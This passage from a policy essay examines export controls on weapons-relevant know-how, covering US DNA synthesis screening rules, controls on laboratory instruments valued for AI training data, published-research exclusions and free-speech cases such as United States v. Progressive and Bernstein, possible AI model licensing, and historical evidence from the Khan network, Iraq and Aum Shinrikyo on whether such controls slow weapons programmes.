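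NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards and test screening systems by trying to get dangerous orders past them. Under the policy, benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

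A researcher who violates the policy can lose her funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against her whole institution. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. As of December 2026, a supplier with only private customers has no general legal duty to screen their orders. Bills in both houses of Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would extend screening beyond federally funded buyers. Both will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the current one passes them first. NTI wants Congress to combine the two bills early in the new session.

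Other countries are at a similar stage. British ministers are considering a legal duty to screen, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, and the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the US market. That incentive affects only suppliers who sell to American universities. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk, and a buyer rejected by one company can try another abroad.

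Technical change is also making screening harder. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio call the new policy a big step but warn that checking only long, gene-length orders is no longer enough. They add that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless companies update them. They aim to have more than 80% of providers screening both orders and customers by 2030. That could still leave up to a fifth that don't, and they hope to keep malicious buyers from finding out which providers those are.

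A DNA supplier has better evidence than most exporters because it sees exactly what the customer wants to make and can check it against a list. It can also report a suspicious order to the FBI, which may matter more than refusing it if the customer is trying other suppliers. But the check works only if the software recognises the sequence as dangerous, and the supplier still has to judge whether a customer who orders a listed sequence and appears to be a vaccine researcher really is one.

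### Laboratory equipment and data for AI

In January 2025, BIS extended export controls to equipment that is useful mainly for the data it produces. It added two kinds of advanced laboratory instrument, and the technology for them, to the Commerce Control List. The first measures and sorts individual cells by many characteristics at once, and the second is a mass spectrometer that can analyse whole proteins. Medical researchers use both, for example to study cancer and the immune system.

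BIS was concerned that the instruments produce large amounts of detailed, high-quality biological data, which developers could use to build AI models and biological design tools. It said the resulting biotechnology could have military uses, including enhancing soldiers' performance, connecting brains to machines and, possibly, biological weapons. The rule took effect immediately, although BIS invited comments on it.

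The instrument's connection to a weapon is much less direct than a fermenter's. A foreign laboratory would have to buy the instrument, collect the data, train a model and then learn something from the model that it could use in a weapon. BIS would be controlling the first step because it is far easier to stop a large machine at a port than to stop the data files produced in later steps.

The rule can slow a laboratory that needs to generate new data and cannot buy a comparable instrument elsewhere, but it does little to slow one that can train its model on published data. BIS also imposed the rule without waiting for the Australia Group to add the instruments to its common lists, so other members had no duty to control them or to consult the United States before selling one to a customer it had refused.

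## Published knowledge, basic research and free speech

The EAR deliberately exclude unclassified technology that is open to the public and the results of basic research that scientists intend to publish. This is the largest gap in export control, and it allows scientists in a foreign weapons programme to read a great deal of relevant science without permission.

### What counts as published

Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology is "published" once someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Library books, subscriptions that anyone can buy, talks at open conferences and postings on public websites all qualify. So does a manuscript that an author sends to a journal, if she intends it to become public on acceptance. A biologist in Ohio can therefore send such a draft to reviewers in Brazil without a licence.

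The EAR do not require the owner of a technology to ask BIS before publishing it. The reactor company needs a licence to email its production drawing to one customer in São Paulo, but it could post the same drawing on a public website without one. Few companies would do this, because it would give the design to their competitors. Export control of industrial know-how therefore depends on companies keeping it secret. Academics have the opposite incentive, since their careers depend on publishing.

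A US person who sets out to help a weapons programme needs a licence even if the information involved has been published. A separate criminal law makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intent that it be used in a violent federal crime, or knowing that the pupil intends to use it that way. Neither rule affects a scientist who simply publishes her results.

BIS still controls two kinds of published material: some encryption software, and files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Both have led to free-speech lawsuits.

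### Fundamental research

The exclusion for basic research is in BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Research is "fundamental" if scientists ordinarily publish and widely share such results, and if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Both company and university research can qualify. The sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent. But if the researchers decide to keep a result confidential, the EAR can apply to it.

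The exclusion covers the results of the research, but not controlled technology used in it. If the Brazilian postdoc is free to publish her corrosion results, she can discuss them with anyone before publication. Her employer still needs a licence before she reads the production drawing, even if she needs the drawing to design the experiment.

The matching ITAR rule is narrower. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain* (2022), an open conference counts only if it takes place in the United States, and fundamental research counts only at accredited American institutions of higher learning. The rule covers books, subscriptions, libraries and patents, but other kinds of public release count as "public domain" only after the responsible government department approves them. An engineer who posts unpublished technical data about a missile on her own website without that approval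 has therefore probably broken the rules.

### Directive 189

The policy behind the research exclusion dates from the Cold War, when officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were collecting military technology from American universities. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by the former Cornell president Dale Corson, found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

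President Reagan adopted much of that reasoning in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded research, the directive says agencies should use classification, and should decide whether to classify a project before they award the money.

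A 1985 editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, welcomed the directive as a milestone in a debate that had run since 1976. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, another commentary from the time, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The directive allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", which include the export control acts. It is also only a presidential policy, so a later president could withdraw it.

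None has. The Defense Department reaffirmed the directive in guidance released in August 2025, according to COGR (2025), an association of research universities. The government has instead increasingly restricted who takes part in research. Congress has barred the department from funding universities that do fundamental research with certain listed foreign organisations, according to the university association AAU. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) adds a plan to deny fundamental research funding to high-risk entities, including listed Chinese military companies, and to automatically vet grant proposals.

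### The argument for leaving public science alone

The case for these exclusions has three premises. Controlling information that is already public is futile because nobody can withdraw it. Open science has practical benefits and lets researchers correct each other's mistakes. And if some information is too dangerous to share, the government should classify it. If all three premises are right, export licensing of published science serves no useful purpose.

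The argument that controls are futile is very strong for a journal article that thousands of libraries already hold. Requiring a licence would burden honest exporters without stopping a weapons programme from downloading the article. But the exclusions also cover a manuscript that only its author has read, and a company's secret process on the day it decides to publish. Control could still work in those cases, so the argument for excluding them has to rest on the value of openness.

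Public facts are also easier for some people to find and use than for others. They may be scattered across hundreds of papers, some of them wrong. Someone who finds and organizes the right ones can save a reader years of work, so an article made entirely from public facts could still create a new danger. The US government made this argument in court in 1979.

### United States v. Progressive

*The Progressive*, a small left-wing monthly, commissioned the freelance writer Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland had taken a few undergraduate science courses and had no security clearance. Over six months he read public sources and, with the Department of Energy's permission, visited weapons plants and interviewed employees. He wrote an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that government secrecy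 was ineffective and kept the public out of an important debate.

In February 1979 the magazine asked the department to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and on 8 March the government sued to stop publication.

An order that stops someone from publishing is called a "prior restraint", and American courts presume that it violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In Morland's case, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren wrote that the situation was different because the Pentagon Papers were historical, while Morland's article concerned a current weapon and fell under a specific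 statute. He granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March.

Warren accepted that some of the information was public, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He relied partly on an affidavit from the physicist Hans Bethe. He added that even gathering the public parts had required skill, because Morland had to recognise which facts mattered and ask the right questions. Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not consider it a do-it-yourself guide, since building one takes a large industry and many scientists.

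Warren based his decision on a "disparity of risk". He reasoned that a wrongly silenced magazine could publish later, but nobody could reverse a nuclear war. The argument is serious, but it could justify banning almost anything with a small chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Warren also had no reliable way to estimate that chance. A government laboratory employee swore that any competent physicist could work out the magazine article's contents from an encyclopedia article, and Warren relied on written statements, without cross-examination, to decide between the experts.

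The injunction then drew more people into the search. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Warren still refused to lift the injunction, because officials had declassified the reports by mistake. Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby, wrote his own account in a letter to a senator, and a Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September. The government then dropped the case, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts, and Morland's article appeared that November.

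The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued no opinion in the appeal. Its entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists of the word "Dismissed". No higher court ever decided whether the government can stop people from publishing nuclear weapons information they worked out for themselves. MTSU describes Warren's opinion as a precedent for later cases, but no other court has to follow it.

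The case supports the objection about assembled facts, because Morland produced something that Bethe believed scientists outside the weapons programme did not know. It also shows that a ban may gain little time. The injunction lasted about six months, and by then another amateur had done similar work from public sources.

### The H5N1 papers

The other two premises, that open science is valuable and that classification can handle the exceptions, faced a harder test in biology. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as a stand-in for people. The teams argued that health officials needed the results to recognise a dangerous change in wild viruses. Critics feared that a terrorist might repeat the experiments,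 or that the virus might escape from a careless laboratory.

The US government had helped fund both projects. In December 2011 its biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details others would need to repeat the work. The government would find a way to give the full versions to scientists with a good reason to see them.

Export controls complicated that compromise. The American exclusion for fundamental research covers only work that researchers are free to publish, so the withheld details could have lost their exemption. Sending them to flu laboratories in the countries where the virus was spreading might then have required licences. Classification would have been worse, because it would have kept the results from most of the foreign health officials who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and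 supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's.

Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May. But the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science* in Washington. He first threatened to submit it without one, then applied under protest. The government granted the licence in April, and his paper appeared in June.

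Erasmus went to court over whether it had needed a licence. The EU rules exempt information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", which they define as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim. In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government. It found that the project had a practical aim. It also found that Fouchier had gone beyond the existing literature in how he selected and combined known methods, so, like Warren, it treated the combination as new.

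The European Society for Virology objected that the ruling could affect much ordinary research on infectious diseases. In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set the ruling aside on procedural grounds, because Erasmus had received its licence and no longer had a sufficient legal interest in the challenge. The court did not decide whether scientists need a licence to publish such work.

The Dutch rule gave officials a last chance to stop a dangerous paper. American officials had no such chance under the EAR, which lets a scientist in Wisconsin submit a paper to a journal in London without an export licence. But the Dutch officials had to weigh the public health value of specialised virology against a risk that experts disputed. Their decision also did not bind the team in Wisconsin, which was publishing similar work.

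Openness has probably done far more good than harm in science as a whole, but some papers may still not be worth publishing in full. The Corson panel's finding does not rule this out, because it concerned the Soviet military, which had many other sources of information. A small group with few scientists might learn much more from a single paper.

Outside nuclear physics, the classification premise is the weakest of the three. American officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. They cannot simply classify a virology paper from a privately funded laboratory, and they have no authority over one from a laboratory in Rotterdam. Even in a federally funded project, nobody may know that a result is dangerous until the experiment has worked. Reviewing risky experiments before they begin avoids some of these problems, because there are no results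 yet to suppress.

### When source code counts as speech

In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. In 1996 the government moved most encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, so the case became *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a challenge to the EAR.

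The government argued that it was regulating what the software did, not any idea it expressed. Bernstein replied that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The district court agreed with him, and in May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel upheld its decision two to one. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, that the process had no firm final deadline, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

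That victory set no binding precedent either, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed the encryption rules in January 2000, the rehearing never took place, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, obtained a more lasting ruling. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing source code without a licence but needed one to export the software electronically. A district judge found that source code was mainly functional and ruled against him. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley*, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

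The Sixth Circuit added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules were valid. Under *Junger*, then, a programmer can make a free-speech argument but may still lose. In 2008 a federal judge in Arizona rejected a "code is speech" argument from an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear simulation software.

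A dispute over gun files tested how far this protection extends. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down files for making a plastic pistol on a 3D printer. The company sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules, but it did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The government settled in 2018, and several states went to court to stop the files from spreading.

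When the government moved many firearms to the Commerce Department's list in 2020, a judge kept the gun files under the State Department's stricter rules. The Ninth Circuit overturned that order in 2021, and BIS's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) announced that the bureau had taken control of the files. Under the current eCFR text, a file posted online remains subject to the EAR if a machine can use it directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver. In February 2026 the Third Circuit rejected Defense Distributed's challenge to a New Jersey law against distributing such files, holding that the First Amendment does not protect code merely because it is code.

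### Would free speech limit AI licensing?

If the US government required a licence to release an AI model, the developer could argue that the requirement was a prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms that engineers use to train and run models, because people write, read and discuss them. It probably does not protect the weights, which they compare to object code, because weights are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses them number by number.

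The comparison is reasonable, but little case law supports it. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*, but the panel expressly left that question open, and its opinion was later withdrawn. Their test also seems too strict, since the First Amendment protects a song even though nobody reads the music file number by number. A developer could add that researchers share weights so that others can study them, much as cryptographers shared Snuffle. The government's best reply is that a song file contains something its maker meant to say, while most of what a model can produce is unknown even to its developer.

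Scholars disagree about how far the law should protect AI outputs as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person creates with a model, because the model is a tool for that person's own speech, but they doubt that a model could have speech rights of its own. Peter Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, since no person with rights chose to communicate them. Eugene Volokh emphasises the rights of listeners, which the Supreme Court has recognised even for foreign propaganda. On his reasoning, the reader's interest could matter even if nobody counts as the speaker.

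The kind of restriction matters as much as what it covers. A law that made AI research secret from its creation, as nuclear weapons information is, would face the test from the Pentagon Papers case, which requires the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher think this would be hard to prove for risks that remain speculative.

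A licensing scheme has a better chance. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that a licensing law would need if it restricts protected speech:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- prompt decisions
- access to a court
- a burden on the government to justify each refusal.

These safeguards are unnecessary if a court finds the law content-neutral, meaning that it does not depend on what the speech is about. Such a law needs only a substantial connection to an important government interest. A rule about how securely developers store weights would probably be content-neutral. A rule against releasing models that explain how to make a biological weapon would probably face a much harder test, because an official has to read the answers to apply it. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

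Mark and Scher think that a rule about biological weapons could pass even this test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. The decision supports the argument that preventing terrorism is a compelling interest, but it concerned people working directly with known groups, and the Court stressed that the law did not restrict independent speech. A developer who releases a model to everyone is not working with any particular group, so a court might well treat that case differently.

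Congress could not meet the four safeguards by copying the existing export licensing system. BIS can take months to decide an application, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts its decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. These defects may not matter for a fermenter design that a company wants to keep secret anyway, but they would matter a great deal for model weights or research that a developer wants to publish. The judges in *Bernstein* objected to similar defects in 1999. A safer law would set a firm deadline and require the government to defend a refusal promptly before a judge, who could review sensitive evidence in private.

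## Whether controls on know-how have slowed weapons programmes

Licensing delays research and costs companies sales, so the case for it depends on whether it slows weapons programmes. The evidence comes from a few well-documented cases and some disputed statistics.

### What would count as evidence

Controls on know-how could work by leading a supplier to refuse a request, making a programme slower or more expensive, or deterring a government from starting one.

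Refusals are the easiest outcome to count, but a refused customer may have been honest or found the same help elsewhere. Buyers who expect a refusal don't apply, or they lie about who they are, so the most dangerous programmes may never appear in the figures. Approvals are little more informative. The Commerce Department's inspector general checked 76 of the 17,801 applications that BIS approved for China over five years and found that none broke the regulations, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*. The audit is evidence that officials followed the rules, but not that the rules kept anything from a weapons programme.

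To measure a delay, a researcher needs to know when a programme would have finished without the controls. Costs are hard to measure because weapons budgets are secret. A programme that never began leaves almost no record, and the government may have held back for other reasons, such as an ally's protection or a lack of money.

Historians also know most about the programmes that succeeded and those that police or inspectors exposed. Failures of export control lead to trials and books, but when a control works, usually nothing happens that anyone would write about.

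Enforcement totals don't measure whether the controls have slowed weapons programmes either. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* counts 65 criminal convictions, but these include people who smuggled guns to Mexico or aircraft parts to Venezuela. One case involved toxins and chemicals for China, and the defendant received five years' probation.

### The A. Q. Khan network

The worst known failure of nuclear export control began in 1972, when Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job in Amsterdam with a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with centrifuges. He had only a limited security clearance, but his employer let him translate secret centrifuge documents and visit the enrichment plant. When the Dutch authorities became suspicious, his employer moved him to less sensitive work. He left for Pakistan in December 1975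 with centrifuge designs and the names of the companies that made the parts.

The information was classified, so the law already forbade him to take it. Security failed at his workplace, where colleagues gave him documents he should not have seen. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison for attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because officials had not properly served the summons.

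Pakistan then ordered parts from European companies, often legally, because no control list covered them. In 1978 a British company shipped electrical equipment for the programme. Britain then put the equipment under export control and stopped a further order, so Pakistan's buyers looked for the components in Canada. The British control probably delayed the programme somewhat and made it more expensive, but nobody can say by how much. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) reports that China also supplied Pakistan with enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986.

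From 1987 Khan's network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received a weapon design. The network used middlemen in Europe, Dubai and elsewhere, and had parts made at a factory in Malaysia, which had no general law on strategic exports at the time.

In October 2003 American and British intelligence officers arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to Italy on its way to Libya. Inspectors found thousands of centrifuge parts on board. That December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. The seizure may have helped persuade it, but Libya had already been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March. The Belfer Center's *Nonproliferation Strategy in the Centrifuge Age* notes that some of Libya's centrifuge parts ended up at Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

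Afterwards, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in April 2004, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added a catch-all control to its guidelines that year. Pakistan passed an export control law in 2004, and Malaysia passed one in 2010. These changes made it harder to run such a business from a country without controls. They did much less to prevent leaks like the original one, which came from an employee with access to secrets in a country that already had strict laws.

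Governments and scholars also disagree about whether Khan acted alone. In 2004 he took sole responsibility on Pakistani television, and the president pardoned him. Kroenig argues that the transfers were state policy because heads of state and army chiefs actively supported them. If he is right, better Pakistani licensing would not have stopped the sales, because licensing officials would have answered to people who approved of the sales. At a Carnegie Endowment event (2010), Kroenig described governments as particularly worrying suppliers because they have the expertise and can undermine export controls.

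The network's customers had very different results. Libya still had much of its equipment in boxes when it gave up its programme. Iran and North Korea had more engineers and kept working for years, and both eventually ran enrichment plants. Even a customer who could buy the drawings and the parts needed people who could make them work.

### Iraq before 1991

Iraq bought much of what it needed without a secret network on Khan's scale. From 1985 to 1990 the US Commerce Department approved 771 licences for exports to Iraq, worth about $1.5 billion. Many of the goods had ordinary uses, but some went to organisations that worked on weapons. Western governments wanted Iraq to hold out in its war with Iran, and their exporters were keen to sell. In Britain, Iraqi interests bought the machine-tool company Matrix Churchill, which then sold to Iraqi arms factories with the government's permission.

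Iraq also bought know-how directly. In the late 1980s, German engineers who had worked on centrifuges sold it designs and advice. One of them, Karl-Heinz Schaab, later received a suspended sentence for treason. Controls on technical assistance are meant to stop help like his, but the authorities learned of it only after the 1991 Gulf War.

Even so, Iraq spent billions of dollars without building a nuclear weapon. Kroenig describes a decade of failed attempts at several enrichment methods. Estimates of how close Iraq was to a weapon when the war stopped the programme range from months to years. Export controls explain little of Iraq's failure, given how much it managed to buy. Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, technical failures and the war probably mattered more.

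Iraq's chemical programme was much more successful. Several countries tightened their controls in 1984, but Iraq went on using chemical weapons on a large scale until 1988. By the time the controls came in, it already had plants, trained staff and other suppliers. Controls imposed before a programme's staff have learned the basic skills may work better, but Iraq's case does not test this.

### Aum Shinrikyo

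Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members, including graduates of good science departments, and by some estimates assets of around $1 billion. Its members could also read the open scientific literature.

Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme is not known to have killed anyone. The cult released what it believed to be dangerous agents around Tokyo several times. The bacteria used in one 1993 attempt turned out to be a harmless vaccine strain.

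The cult's attacks with the nerve agent sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 14 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, counting a victim who died in 2020. Thousands more needed treatment. The chemical programme was meant to produce sarin by the tonne, but its plant never worked as planned. The cult made the batch for the subway in a hurry, after destroying most of its earlier stock for fear of a police raid.

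Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum Shinrikyo for a 2011 report and found that the cult's chemists were better suited to their task than its biologists. The leader chose people for loyalty and kept changing his plans. The need for secrecy kept members from asking outside experts for help.

Export controls played little part in what happened with Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme. The cult's scientists were mostly Japanese citizens who had trained at Japanese universities, and it bought most of its chemicals in Japan through front companies. No foreign recipient was involved, so licensing officers had no reason to investigate. The case suggests that money and published science are not enough to produce a reliable weapon. But Aum killed more than 20 people with a badly run programme, and might have killed many more with better managers.

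### Skills that documents do not convey

Scholars often attribute such failures to tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and that documents do not fully convey. For example, a cook following a recipe may not know when a sauce is thick enough if they have never made it before.

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied this idea to nuclear weapons. They interviewed American weapon designers, who said their work depended on judgement that newcomers learned from experienced colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared national programmes. Britain, whose scientists had worked on the American bomb, took almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, while the wartime American project had taken about three. If written information were enough, later programmes such as Britain's should have been much faster than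 the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped working and training successors, some of the skill could disappear, and nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented".

Britain had less money and fewer people than the wartime project, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* handles this problem better, because some of her evidence comes from within a single country. Staff at a new Soviet biological weapons plant in Kazakhstan had written procedures from an existing site, but they still needed years of work and help from specialists who moved from the older sites. She also found that secrecy and political interference kept scientists in several programmes from learning from each other. By her account, controls that push a programme into hiding can slow it even when they don't keep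 any document from it.

Foreign help has often included people as well as documents. Kroenig notes that Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant there was fully working. France trained Israeli scientists at its own nuclear sites and let Israelis observe its weapon tests.

If the main obstacle to building these weapons is a lack of tacit knowledge, controlling people and training may matter more than controlling documents. That would support the rules on technical assistance, deemed exports and Americans who work for foreign weapons programmes. An experienced engineer who changes employer would also be more worrying than a stolen drawing. But transfers of know-how through people and training are also the hardest for officials to detect.

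R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, has probably made the most damaging objection. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and rejected the belief that most countries can obtain the technology only by importing it, according to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014). MIT News reported his finding that existing non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. If engineers can acquire the skill through trial and error, a lack of teachers delays them but doesn't stop them. However, Kemp studied only programmes that had been started, so his work can't show how many governments decided the task was too difficult to attempt.

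The tacit knowledge argument is also hard to disprove, because a scholar can attribute the failure of any group with good documents to a lack of tacit knowledge, and its success to having some. Aum's failures fit the argument, but bad management explains many of them just as well. A programme can also hire people who have the skill, as Iraq did.

The skill a task requires can also fall. Automated equipment, ready-made kits and specialist services now do work that once took years of practice, and researchers have begun to test whether novices can do the rest with help from AI models. Evidence from the 1940s or the 1990s may therefore overstate the difficulty today. It is probably still true that documents alone are rarely enough for a large and reliable programme.

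### Statistical studies of nuclear assistance

Political scientists have tried to look beyond individual cases by comparing many countries. Kroenig collected data on every country for each year from 1945 to 2000 and found 12 that had received "sensitive" assistance, meaning help building a weapon, a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or help with an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

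He then estimated how such help changed the chance that a country without nuclear weapons would acquire them in a given year. His model allowed for wealth, industrial capacity, military rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Sensitive assistance raised the chance by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 countries that had weapons programmes, the increase was 338%. Industrial capacity had a larger effect, multiplying the chance by about 30.

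These effects are very large but rest on few cases. Only nine countries acquired nuclear weapons in the period, and only three of those, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive assistance. The result remains statistically significant if Kroenig leaves out any one of the three, but not if he leaves out any two. His published standard error also implies a range from roughly double to 28 times the chance.

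Suppliers do not choose recipients at random. France may have helped Israel because Israel was already determined to build a weapon, and a determined country is more likely to succeed even without help. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar countries that had received no help, and the estimated effect of help grew to more than 1,200%. But he could match countries only on factors he had measured, such as wealth and rivalries, and he had not measured determination.

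Some of Kroenig's classifications are also awkward. He cites Egypt as a country that never got a bomb because suppliers, including the Soviet Union and China, turned it down, but his table lists it as a recipient of French help with reprocessing from 1980. He counts Iraq as a recipient because of Italian help in 1976, but does not count its later purchases of machine tools and other equipment from private companies.

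In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civil nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they faced security threats. He argued that this holds even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying reactors, and supported the statistics with case studies of India and Pakistan. If he is right, the American practice of approving ordinary reactor know-how for a long list of countries carries more risk than officials assume.

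Kroenig found nearly the opposite when he tested the effect of help with building research and power reactors. Countries that had received this help were, if anything, less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. He suggested that the Non-Proliferation Treaty might be working as intended, with countries giving up weapons in return for civil technology. Kroenig was also one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), *Correspondence*.

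Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because they counted different things. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. Miller counted reactors instead. In a given year, a country with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for other countries. When he counted only working reactors, countries that had one were less likely to start a weapons programme than those that didn't (0.17% against 0.25%).

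Richer and more industrial countries are more likely to have reactors and are also better able to build weapons. Once Miller allowed for this, countries with reactors running or under construction had about 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The link is noticeably weaker without Iran, which is hard to classify because its reactor project was suspended when its weapons programme began. North Korea is just as hard to classify because construction of its foreign-supplied power reactors stopped after about a year.

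Miller's explanation is that civil nuclear programmes make a country easier to watch and to punish. American intelligence agencies underestimated weapons programmes in about 15% of their assessments of countries with reactors running or under construction, and in about 52% of their assessments of other countries. The countries with reactors were also more than three times as likely to face American sanctions in a given year. Miller used only declassified assessments, which may not be representative because governments don't declassify at random. Still, if he is right, sharing know-how on conditions may sometimes restrain a country more than refusing it, because the country then has something to lose.

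Bell (2016), in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation*, re-tested the factors that earlier statistical work had linked to proliferation. Only a minority explained the existing pattern well, and even fewer helped to predict new cases. Bell concluded that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor has no effect. Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, share most of his doubts and suggest that researchers may lack the data for reliable statistical models. There may be too few nuclear powers for this kind of analysis.

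None of these studies tests licensing itself. Kroenig's results are the most useful, since they suggest that refusing to supply whole enrichment or reprocessing plants probably slows weapons programmes. They offer little support for requiring a licence to discuss an ordinary piece of equipment, because he did not measure transfers that small.

### What licensing costs

BIS took 62 days on average to process an application in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. BIS reports that the average had already reached 60 days in 2024, under the previous administration, and the 2025 figure includes a 43-day government shutdown. Senators and exporters have blamed BIS's current leadership for the slowdown, and the Senate Banking Committee letter notes that the Commerce Department has lost roughly a fifth of its staff.

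The average leaves out applications still pending at BIS. Some companies have waited one to two years, according to the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026). In its survey, 56% of companies said comparable licences used to take one to three months. Only 30% thought BIS largely kept to its own procedures and timelines, while 47% thought so of the other export control agencies. The council represents companies that trade with China, so its members probably face longer waits than, say, a firm selling a fermenter to Brazil.

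BIS also processed nearly 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023. Part of the drop is harmless, because BIS relaxed its rules for Australia and the United Kingdom and some exporters no longer had to apply. Applications for those two countries fell by about half in early 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing Impact of Reduced Licensing Requirements for Australia, UK, Official Says* (2025).

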